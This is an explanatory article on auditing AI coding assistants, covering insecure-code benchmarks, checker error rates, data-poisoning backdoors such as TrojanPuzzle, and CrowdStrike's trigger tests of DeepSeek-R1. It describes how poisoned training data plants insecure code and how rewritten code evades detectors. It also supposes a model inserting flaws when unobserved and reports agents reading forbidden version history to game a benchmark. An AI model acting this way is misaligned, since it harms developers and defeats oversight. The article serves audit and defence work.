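# Auditing AI coding assistants for insecure habits, hidden triggers and signs of deliberate flaws

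## What an audit looks for, and what it compares

AI coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code write or edit code using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text it is given. Developers who accept an assistant's code also accept any vulnerabilities in it, meaning flaws that an attacker can use, and they can seldom inspect how the model was trained. An audit tests whether the assistant repeatedly writes insecure code, whether hidden conditions change its behaviour or bring out content nobody requested, and whether the pattern of its flaws suggests intent.

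Audits have more to cover now that coding assistants can do more. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) divides the history of these assistants into inline code completion (from 2020), chat (from 2022) and agents that open files, run commands and browse the web (from 2024). An attacker could do little to a completion tool except corrupt its training data or tamper with its output. An agent also acts on text it finds in files and on web pages, and strangers may have written some of that text.

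### One insecure line

Suppose a developer is building a website in Python with Flask, a popular web framework, and asks an assistant for a function that reads a username from the page's address and shows that user's profile. The usual answer calls Flask's own `render_template()`:

```python
@app.route("/profile")
def profile():
    username = request.args.get("username", "")
    return render_template("profile.html", username=username)
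```

The assistant might instead replace the last line with a direct call to jinja2, the template library that Flask uses underneath:

```python
    with open("templates/profile.html") as f:
        return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(username=username)
```

The two pages look identical for a visitor called Anna, but they differ when the username contains HTML, the language of web pages. According to Flask's *Templates* documentation, `render_template()` turns on autoescaping for files ending in .html, which replaces characters such as `<` with harmless codes so that the browser displays them as text. On its own, jinja2 leaves autoescaping off, so an attacker can send someone a link in which the username is a small script, and the victim's browser will run it as though it belonged to the site.

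This is cross-site scripting, number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. According to MITRE's *CWE-79* entry, in most such attacks the script steals private information from the victim's cookies, such as the session data that keeps a user logged in. In the worst cases, the attacker gains full control of the account.

However, a direct call to jinja2 is not always a flaw. If a program uses one to fill in a plain-text e-mail, no browser will run a script from the result. GitHub's *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False* shows one unsafe use of the library and two safe ones, in which the programmer has turned escaping on. Auditors therefore need a way to judge whether code is insecure before they can count it.

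Auditors mostly use two kinds of checker: static analysers and LLM judges. A static analyser, such as CodeQL or Semgrep, looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it. Semgrep's *direct-use-of-jinja2* rule flags direct calls to Jinja2 with a warning that they may bypass escaping "if not done properly", so the developer still has to check whether the call is safe. An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of another, and it can take the surrounding code into account. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use one to assess whether a pattern that a model keeps producing is vulnerable. They also report that attackers got insecure code past static analysers, LLM-based detectors and human readers by rewriting it into an equivalent but less familiar form.

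Checkers also flag secure code. The false alarm rate is the share of secure programs that a checker wrongly flags or, where the test judges whole models, the share of clean models (those with no planted backdoor) that it wrongly flags. A checker with a 5% false alarm rate will wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 secure programs. Running the same checker on two models removes only part of this problem. If one model tends to call jinja2 directly with escaping switched on, a rule that flags every direct call will count that model's secure code as insecure.

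### Where the line can enter

The model may not be responsible for the jinja2 call, because it is only one component of the assistant. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a model inside a "harness", the surrounding software that supplies tools and decides what text the model sees. When a developer types a request into the terminal or an editor extension, the harness combines it with a system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), the contents of project files, and notes from earlier sessions. The model reads all this and replies, often with a request to use a tool, for example to edit a file or run tests. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats.

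The insecure line could come from any of these parts. The model may have learned it in training. A system prompt that requires short, self-contained answers might make it more likely. The assistant may have copied it from the project's older code; VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* explains that Copilot uses an index of the developer's repositories to find relevant files. The assistant may also be following a rule file, which *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) describes as lasting instructions from developers for a project, team or user. Another possible source is the notes that the model saved in earlier sessions; Claude Code loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these at the start of each new session. A web page that a tool fetched could recommend the call, and a faulty editor extension could corrupt a correct edit while writing it to the file.

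Some unrequested content also has an ordinary explanation. Claude Code adds its own instructions to the conversation, and Anthropic warns users that these may be the source of a rule they never wrote, such as one that adds a co-author credit to each commit.

Faults outside the model are common. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, examined 3,864 bugs that users had reported in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They located 37.6% in the stage that invokes tools and 25% in the stage that executes commands. These were product malfunctions, and only 1.7% concerned security, so the study does not show how often a harness makes the generated code insecure.

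Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies. The API, which gives customers direct access to the same models, was unaffected, so tests run through it in March or April would not have found these problems. The complaints were about the quality of the work, and Anthropic did not report a rise in vulnerabilities, but a change that made code less secure could be introduced in the same way.

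### Five explanations

Once an auditor has the line and knows which components were in play, at least five accounts of it remain possible.

An unusual line of code may be an ordinary mistake. Assistants generally pick each next fragment of text with some randomness, so the same request can produce `render_template()` nineteen times and jinja2 once. An auditor can check by repeating the request many times in fresh sessions. If the line stays rare and follows no pattern, randomness is probably enough to explain it.

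If the line keeps coming back, the model may have a general insecure habit. Public code contains many innocent sources for one. In a GitHub discussion, a user pointed out that the first example in a basic section of jinja2's documentation was open to cross-site scripting. The reply was that changing the default would break everybody's code, but that corrections to the documentation were welcome. A model trained on years of programs in this style may reproduce it. If so, the line should recur across unrelated web tasks and different wordings, even after the auditor removes the project files, rules and stored notes. Escapes should also be missing in code that has nothing to do with Flask.

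The habit may instead depend on context. For example, the model may usually write the safe call but write the unsafe one much more often when the prompt mentions a particular client. To check, the auditor runs a paired-prompt test, which gives the same coding task with and without one detail and compares the results. The detail has to be irrelevant to the task, because an assistant that calls jinja2 when every neighbouring file does may just be following the project's conventions. Even if the code does depend on an irrelevant detail, that doesn't show that anybody planted the habit, since the training data connected with that detail may just have been worse.

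A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The usual way to plant one is poisoning, which means corrupting the training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour, with or without a trigger. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) explains the simplest version with this pair of calls. The attacker collects public files that use `render_template()`, swaps in the jinja2 call, and publishes the altered copies where a model's developers are likely to gather them. The jinja2 call is the attack target, the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to produce.

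From the outside, a backdoor can look exactly like a habit tied to context. A sharp switch from almost never writing a construction to almost always writing it would raise suspicion, as would the same construction recurring in a model that otherwise writes careful code. The trigger may also be part of the developer's ordinary work, as in the example from Aghakhani and colleagues, where it is any function that renders a template for a Flask page. Poisoning without a trigger resembles a general habit even more closely. Evidence about origin would distinguish planted cases from innocent ones: altered files in the training data, or a model that was trained the same way without those files and no longer writes the line. All this assumes that the auditor already suspects a particular trigger; finding an unknown one is much harder.

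The last possibility is that the model could have written the safe line but chose the unsafe one because of some aim that came from its instructions or its training. An auditor can start by showing the model its own function and asking for a security review. If the model identifies the missing escaping, ignorance becomes a weak explanation, though the flaw might still be a habit, since people also type things they know are wrong. Stronger evidence of a choice would be a flaw that appeared or disappeared depending on what the model was told about later review, or a comment beside the line that falsely described the input as escaped. Even then, a person could have planted a backdoor that is triggered when there is no reviewer, so the auditor would want to see the pattern hold across many differently worded situations before calling it a choice.

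### What the auditor can reach

An auditor's access determines which of these accounts they can test. At the lowest level, they can only send prompts and read the answers. Any customer can do this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this level of access typical of most current third-party evaluations.

The next level is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the vendor's harness and examine its internal activity as it writes the line. The developer has the weights, and so does the public if the developer releases an open-weight model. If a model is available only through an online service, outsiders can examine only its outputs. For example, a backdoor scanner that Microsoft has described needs the model files, so it cannot test such services.

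Even an auditor who can see the weights, the training procedure and the source code typically does not get the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The provider normally has it, at least for its own training runs. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use that data to trace a bad completion that a user has reported. A language model summarises the completion's unsafe logic, and the method then searches the provider's fine-tuning examples for code with the same logic. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data.) In most of the experiments, the task was to find 20 planted examples among 80,000 clean ones. The paper does not cover bad completions with other causes, such as imbalances in the data. In practice, an honest but careless tutorial could match the jinja2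 line just as well as a planted file.

A company that runs someone else's model falls between these levels. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call its position grey-box. The company has the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but not the weights. It can look up which rule file the model had in its context when it wrote the line. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

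Researchers disagree about how useful outputs alone are to an audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outputs are not enough for a rigorous audit, because internal access allows stronger attacks and closer interpretation, and documents about development help auditors choose better tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later that year, defends outputs as the minimum for any audit because they are concrete evidence about the system being tested. Both positions seem right for the jinja2 line. Repeated prompts can do much to separate a mistake from a habit, and a general habit from one tied to context, but they can hardly show who put the habit there.

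### Why one snippet proves little

To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, suppose that a clean model writes the jinja2 line in 4% of its answers to the profile request, that a poisoned one writes it in 80%, and that one model in 10,000 is poisoned. Seeing the line once multiplies the odds of poisoning by 20 (80 divided by 4), which only raises them from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500.

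A clean model that produces the flaw 4% of the time would produce it in ten of twenty fresh attempts less than once in a hundred million such trials. But the auditor can get the 4% figure only by measuring something else. The result also doesn't point to poisoning in particular, since a clean model with a bad habit might easily reach 50%. The auditor therefore needs a comparison, and usually more than one. Each comparison uses the vulnerability rate, which is the share of a model's generated programs that a stated checker judges vulnerable. Benchmarks measure this rate over many kinds of task.

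| Compare with | A higher rate in the tested assistant suggests | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, same requests | A habit or planted behaviour particular to this model | Both models may have learned from the same bad public code |
| Another prompt, same model | Some feature of the prompt or its context brings out the flaw | Whether anyone planted that connection |
| An earlier version, same requests | Something changed in the model or the harness | Which component changed |
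| Human code for the same tasks | The assistant adds risk beyond what developers would have created anyway | Where the habit came from |

Anthropic's investigation shows that these comparisons sometimes have to detect small differences. Anthropic had tested the new system prompt internally for weeks and found no harm. When it later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests on each variant, one test showed a 3% drop. According to InfoQ (2026), the original tests were too narrow to detect a drop of that size, and Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public.

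Meanwhile Stella Laurenzo, a user outside Anthropic, had examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that over time the tool had moved from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's account did not confirm everything in her report, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched closely. She could make the comparison because she had the old sessions. Without such records, a comparison may be impossible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider can update a model silently, and that an outside investigator has no established way to prove which version gave an answer. An auditor who expects to need a baseline therefore has to collect it in advance, with the full prompts, dates and version numbers.

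## Benchmarks that measure how often generated code is insecure

A security benchmark is a fixed set of coding tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, so vulnerability rates can be compared across models. Running one is the most direct way to look for a general habit of writing insecure code.

Pearce and colleagues established the method in 2021 with a study of GitHub Copilot. They gave Copilot 89 scenarios based on the weakness types that MITRE considers most dangerous, and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026). Copilot was then a completion tool, so the figure is weak evidence about current assistants, but later benchmarks follow much the same steps.

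### From a task to a rate

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, test whether models can write the whole backend of a web application, meaning the part that runs on the server. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the tasks. BaxBench has 28 scenarios, each with a description of an application and a precise list of the requests it has to answer. The model must build each application in 14 web frameworks, which makes 392 tasks.
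2. Collect answers. Several attempts per task give a steadier rate than one. In a follow-up study, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, took three answers per task from ordinary models but only one from reasoning models, which cost more to run.
3. Check that the program works. The testers start it in an isolated environment, send it ordinary requests and compare the replies with the specification.
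4. Check that it is secure. The testers attack the running program. For example, they can hide a random string in a file that users should not be able to read, and then try to fetch it through the application. If the string comes back, the program is vulnerable.
5. Report a rate. The main score is the share of tasks for which the program works and no attack succeeds.

The score has to combine function and security because it is easy to write secure code that does nothing useful. For example, an application that returns an error for every request will resist nearly any attack.

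The choice of score can change which run looks better. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model with no security advice wrote 26 working backends for BaxBench's 28 scenarios, and 17 of those (65%) withstood the attacks. In another run, an agent that received specific security requirements and used a different framework wrote only 19 working backends, but 16 of them (84%) withstood the attacks. The second run had a higher percentage of secure backends among those that worked, but it produced one fewer backend that both worked and withstood the attacks. The runs differed in too many ways to measure the effect of the requirements.

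A combined score can also mislead when reported alone. In *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five models rewrote functions in real Java projects, and fewer than 6% of first attempts both worked and were secure. The rest were not necessarily insecure, because most attempts failed the functional tests, which even the best model's code passed in only 16% of cases. A useful report therefore gives the functional pass rate alongside the combined score.

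### Four kinds of checker

Static analysers are practical to run on thousands of programs, but many of their alerts are wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 89 CodeQL alerts by hand and found that only 44.9% pointed to a real vulnerability. Static analysers also miss flaws they have no rule for, and flaws that depend on arithmetic they do not carry out.

An exploit, meaning a working attack on the program, is much stronger evidence. Von Arx and colleagues used a language model to write new exploits for BaxBench's scenarios, inspected all 71 and found only one unsound. Their main results exclude attacks that try to use up the server's memory or processing time, since these often succeeded only because the task didn't specify how much traffic the application should handle.

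Exploits find only the flaws their author thought to test for. Von Arx and colleagues ran new exploits on programs that BaxBench's original exploits had already tested, and the new ones flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure. They still missed 164 insecure programs that the original exploits had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored in plain text. A score based on exploits is therefore an upper limit on how secure the code is.

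Leaving out a doubtful type of attack can also mean missing a common problem. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026), resource exhaustion was the most common problem in 28 applications that the security company Theori built with coding agents, at 21% of findings. Theori's scans returned 8,827 detections, and 434 remained after it merged the duplicates and tried to write an exploit for each of the rest.

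Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that some input makes a program go wrong. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, apply it to lines like this one in the language C, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes, so `n` numbers need 4 × `n` bytes. If the program stores that size as a 32-bit number, it cannot go past 4,294,967,295 and starts again from zero. When `n` is 1,073,741,825, the size should be 4,294,967,300 but comes out as 4. The program then reserves room for one number but writes more than a billion, which overwrites other data in memory. A tool called Z3 searches for a value of `n` that causes this, and finding one proves that the code has the flaw.

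The proof depends on how accurately the formula describes the real program. On most current computers, which use 64-bit sizes, this multiplication would not wrap around. The proof also doesn't show that an attacker can choose `n`. Blain and Noiseux tried seven selected findings in practice, and six worked. Formal verification misses any flaw that nobody has expressed as a formula, so their tool, COBALT, also uses ordinary pattern matching to look for suspicious code.

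The founders of the company behind COBALT report that six common tools together missed 97.8% of the flaws that COBALT had proved, and that CodeQL found none of them. But all 90 test cases came from COBALT's own successes, so the comparison cannot show which flaws the other tools catch and COBALT misses.

LLM judges can recognise flaws that are hard to write as rules. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to look for 58 types of cryptographic mistake and requires it to cite the lines at fault. On a sample that experts also marked, GPT-4o found 85.3% of the flaws, and 86.9% of its reports were correct.

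A language model judge can also filter another checker's alerts. Wang and colleagues had several language models discuss each CodeQL alert before a final model decided whether it was correct. This raised the share of correct alerts from 44.9% to 81.7% and kept 98% of the real ones. However, the models saw only code that CodeQL had flagged, so code whose flaws CodeQL missed still counted as secure.

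### Recent scores

SusVibes tests coding agents on changing existing software, which they often do instead of writing new programs. In each task, an agent adds a feature to a real open-source project at a place where the project once had a vulnerability. The independent researcher Ilya Kabanov ran four recent models on the benchmark's 200 tasks, according to Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time*. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

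The table compares his results with those of other benchmarks that score function and security together. AutoBaxBench is a set of 40 new scenarios that von Arx and colleagues generated automatically for under $4 each.

| Benchmark | The model writes | Models tested | Working | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | A small web backend | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of those tested | 81% | 60% |
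| AutoBaxBench | A web backend, usually with more functions | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of those tested | 83% | 36% |
| SusVibes | A feature in an existing project | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| RealSec-bench | A function in an existing Java project | Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% at best | Under 6% |

The BaxBench scores date from late 2025, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. When Vero and colleagues first ran the benchmark in early 2025, about half of all working programs were open to attack. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that share was about a quarter.

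On SusVibes, new models are far better at writing working code than the previous generation, which solved 44–61% of the tasks, but the share of code that is both working and secure has stayed flat. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the working programs contained the vulnerability that the task was testing for.

The newest large survey comes from Veracode, another company that sells code security. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Veracode tested 18 models in autumn 2026, in four programming languages and on four types of weakness: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection (in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records). On average, 62% of the code passed the security check. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate, at 73%.

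*AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the average pass rate was still 56% after a year of testing. Some of the increase since then may come from the choice of models, since TechRadar mentions 11 in the July comparison and 18 in the new one. Veracode attributes most of it to better results on cross-site scripting, though the pass rate there reached only 18%. Results on log injection did not improve much. Preventing it often requires a model to follow data through several functions, whereas cross-site scripting is easier to fix by applying a pattern.

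Veracode's past scores are also a little unclear. TechRadar gives the previous record as 68%, set by GPT-5.5 in July 2026, but Watson (2025), in *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate*, had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025. Either the test changed or the later ranking left out GPT-5 Mini. If the test changed, an auditor could not treat the scores as a trend.

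"Broken by Default" and CIPHER report vulnerability rates without testing whether the code works. For "Broken by Default", Blain and Noiseux gave 500 prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, with rates for individual models ranging from 48.4% to 62.4%. It proved a flaw in 1,055 programs, or 30% of the total, while the other flagged programs only matched a suspicious pattern. In CIPHER, seven models each wrote five answers to every cryptographic prompt, and the judge found a flaw in more than 70% of the answers.

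### Why similar models get different rates

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the spread. In "Broken by Default", which gave each category 100 prompts, the rate of insecure code was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for handling input, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. If Blain and Noiseux had left out the first two categories, which mostly involve C, the average for the same models would have been 42% instead of 55.8%. RealSec-bench is even more lopsided, as 56.2% of its tasks concern log injection.

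Scores also depend on the size of the task. In *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, produced secure and working code in 65% of cases on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of short tasks. Much stronger models scored far lower on SusVibes, but that doesn't show that Gemma is the safer assistant. On AutoBaxBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's combined score was 36% on easy scenarios, 40% on medium ones and 25% on the hardest.

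CIPHER finds flaws in over 70% of cryptographic code, while "Broken by Default" finds them in 25%. The two benchmarks test different models and also define a flaw differently. CIPHER's judge counts a missing step, such as failing to check that an encrypted message is authentic, unless the prompt assigns that step to another part of the program. COBALT, the tool used in "Broken by Default", checks for a much shorter list of problems, mainly weak ciphers and predictable random numbers.

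Ong and Vikati (2026) make a related distinction in their tests of Claude Code and Codex. Twenty-five tests check requirements stated in the prompt, such as blocking ordinary users from the administrator's page. Another eight check protections that the prompt doesn't request, such as a limit on repeated failed logins. An assistant that follows instructions closely could do well on the stated requirements and badly on the unrequested protections.

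Cross-site scripting is the most puzzling case. It is one of the categories where models did worst in Veracode's survey, but Theori reports that it barely appeared in the 28 applications it tested. One possible reason is that a whole application usually relies on a framework that escapes text automatically, as Flask does with `render_template()`, while a short test may require exactly the code that bypasses this escaping. Theori also counted only flaws it could exploit. An auditor would learn little about the jinja2 line from either overall figure.

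Some models also do well because they have seen the answers. The security company Endor Labs runs a public ranking of coding agents based on SusVibes. In Endor Labs (2026), agents looked at a project's version history, which can contain the original fix, despite being told not to. In one setup, this happened in 163 of 200 tasks. The company later found that memorised fixes and scoring errors had inflated some results, especially those of Claude Opus 4.8. It now leaves tasks that models seem to have memorised out of the score, but keeps them as traps.

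Safeguards like these can change the result considerably. At one point, the highest security score in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24%, for the editor Cursor with GPT-5.5. In Kabanov's study, which used the same framework, 24% was the lowest of the four models' scores.

Rankings of models seem more reliable than the rates themselves. The stricter exploits of von Arx and colleagues lowered the BaxBench scores but left the overall pattern among models much the same. So an auditor can put some trust in a finding that one model did better than another on the same benchmark, harness and checker. A claim that "40% of AI code is insecure" means very little without those details. The figure also depends on tasks that researchers wrote, which may be quite different from real users' requests.

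### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Several studies have tested whether adding a sentence about security to the prompt stops a model from writing insecure code, and their results conflict. The added sentence should work if the model writes insecure code only because nobody mentioned security.

Blain and Noiseux reran 50 of their prompts on five models, adding an instruction to follow security best practice and guard against integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250), a difference that may be due to chance. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B got worse by two points, or one program.

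CIPHER is better suited to the question. Each of its 150 tasks has three versions that differ only in their guidance. One encourages a mistake, one is neutral, and the secure version specifies good practice in detail, for instance by ruling out outdated ciphers. The secure version lowered the vulnerability rate only from 74.2% to 71.7%. In other studies, the effect of guidance depended on the model. Vero and colleagues found that a general reminder helped reasoning models but not the rest. Wang and colleagues found that security guidelines helped some models but led others to write code that no longer compiled.

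Andročec's experiment gives the most favourable result for asking a tool to write secure code. He wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each build every application twice, using prompts that were identical except that one included a paragraph of security requirements. He ran the same scanners on all 400 applications. With the extra paragraph, the scanners reported 35% fewer findings per application (95% confidence interval 29–40%), and the reduction was about the same for both tools. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

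Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. "Broken by Default" and CIPHER count a program as vulnerable if it has at least one flaw. Andročec counts findings, and every one of his 400 applications had at least three. If each finding counted as a flaw, his vulnerability rate by the stricter measure would be 100% with or without the paragraph. A developer would still prefer 13 problems to 20 if they were real, but Andročec did not confirm that any of them were exploitable.

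The kind of flaw also matters, because most of the improvement was in settings such as security headers and cookies, which an agent chooses when it builds an application from scratch. A short function has no such settings, and in an existing project somebody has already chosen them. This fits Kabanov's results on SusVibes, where a simple reminder to follow good practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points.

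The paragraph also led the agents to add software packages to meet the new requirements, roughly doubling the average number per application from about three to more than six. They added login or session packages to most of the Node.js applications that had no users. Serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. Three of the new packages accounted for all the warnings that came only from additions. Applications that used alternatives to these three had no such warnings, but there were only 12 of them. Andročec suggests that developers name the packages they want as well as the protections.

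More specific help seems to work better than a general reminder. In Kabanov's study, when models first listed the possible threats to a feature, 43–49% of their solutions were secure and working. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised this to 47–56%. Telling a model to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Gadey and colleagues looked up known vulnerabilities relevant to each task and added them to the prompt, which raised Gemma's score from 65% to 77%.

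Blain and Noiseux gave 89 programs with a proven flaw back to the models that had written them, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. This suggests that models can often recognise flaws in their own code, but the test included no secure programs, so a model that calls everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its programs as vulnerable, and there is no way to tell from this test whether it understood them.

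### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

If an auditor knows how often a checker errs, they can correct the rate it reports. This takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of flawed programs that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of secure programs that it rightly passes (one minus the false alarm rate). The measured rate is made up of real flaws that the checker caught and secure programs that it wrongly flagged:

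measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a checker with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 20% of a model's programs, the true rate of insecure programs is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.15 / 0.80, or 18.75%. At that rate, 1,875 of 10,000 programs would be insecure. The checker would catch about 1,594 of them and wrongly flag about 406 of the 8,125 secure ones, for a total of 2,000 flagged programs, or 20%.

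The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, but they don't always. If the same checker flagged 6% of the programs, the true rate would be only 1.25%, and most of the alerts would be false. If it flagged 4%, the formula would give an impossible negative rate, which would mean that either the estimates of the checker's errors are off or the sample was too small.

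Comparisons between models can mislead when the checker's error rates differ from one model to another. A second model's code might also be flawed in 18.75% of cases, but its safe direct calls to jinja2 might often set off the checker, lowering the checker's specificity for that model to 0.85. The checker would then flag 28% of the second model's programs and 20% of the first's, although the two models are equally insecure. An auditor should therefore estimate the checker's error rates separately for each model.

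To do so, somebody has to examine a random sample of programs by hand, including ones that the checker passed. Few benchmarks publish the figures needed for the formula. Wang and colleagues reviewed only alerts, so their review could not find the flaws that CodeQL missed. Manolov and colleagues report the judge's sensitivity (which they call "recall"), but instead of specificity they report precision, the share of the judge's alerts that are correct. Precision depends on how many programs in the sample are flawed. In the example above it is about 80%, but if only 2% of the programs were flawed, the same checker's precision would be 26%.

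### What a high or low rate means for an audit

Suppose that, after this correction, an assistant leaves out escaping in 30% of ordinary web tasks, while comparable models do so in 5%. If the difference holds across frameworks and differently worded requests, the assistant almost certainly has a general insecure habit, which benchmarks are good at finding.

These benchmarks are poor at finding hidden triggers. If a backdoor responds only to the name of a certain client, the model's score will be the same as a clean model's, because no task mentions that client. Even if one of BaxBench's 392 tasks included the name, it could change the score by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The benchmarks are also poor at finding unplanted habits that depend on context, such as the one CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek-R1, whose code became less secure when the prompt contained certain politically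 sensitive words.

A benchmark can also trigger a backdoor without anyone noticing. The first specification in Andročec's experiment, for example, is for a Flask page that greets visitors by name. On tasks like this, a model poisoned as in the Flask example from Aghakhani and colleagues would repeatedly write the jinja2 line, and its score would look the same as that of a model that had learned the line from careless tutorials.

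## Experiments that change one irrelevant detail in the prompt

Paired-prompt tests, which change one irrelevant detail in a coding request, can expose habits that a benchmark average hides. For the Flask profile page, one prompt might say that the site belongs to a bakery in Lisbon and the other that it belongs to a bakery in Lhasa, Tibet. Both bakeries need the same code, so if the jinja2 line appears much more often for Lhasa over many attempts, the place name has probably changed what the model writes.

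Suppose a model's vulnerability rate is 19% for ordinary prompts and 27.2% for prompts that mention Tibet. If one prompt in a hundred mentions Tibet, the overall rate is 19.08%, which is too close to 19% for a benchmark to detect the difference. A paired-prompt test runs each task both with and without the mention of Tibet, so the full gap of 8.2 percentage points can show up. Because the tasks are the same in both conditions, differences in task difficulty can't explain the gap.

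The irrelevant detail can be as small as a variable's name, which makes no difference to what a program does. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that uses variable names to steer coding agents towards vulnerable code. A phrase such as "a highly sensitive environment" is relevant, because it is a reason to take more care.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test of this kind is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as database access and cryptography, and changed only the system prompt. The prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and they added a type of client, a political or geographical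 reference, or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

They tested 121 configurations of this sentence on 50 tasks, which made 6,050 different prompts. They sent each prompt five times, or 30,250 requests per model. An LLM judge scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers with the same instructions, and the judge's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%.

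Without any trigger words, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", which is relative to the 19% baseline (27.2 is 1.43 times 19). The absolute increase was about 8 percentage points.

Nobody would have avoided DeepSeek-R1 because of its average rate of insecure code. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives ordinary rates of 16% for a Western reasoning model with 120 billion parameters and 51% for a Western model with 70 billion. Even when the prompt mentioned the Tibetan client, DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the smaller Western model did with no client mentioned.

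DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, but the final answer was only a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or online service, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

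However, the way a model is hosted can matter. For *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put 100 questions on topics that are sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1. Its answers differed clearly from those of a mostly Western comparison group, but the answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. Although these were political questions rather than coding tasks, an auditor should still test the copy that developers will use.

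CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. The insecure code would then be a side effect, an example of emergent misalignment. A commentary in Lawfare repeated this explanation, but the experiment does not test it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changed only the country and place names in a request and found that refusals by Chinese-developed models depended on them, but it notes that its design also cannot explain why.

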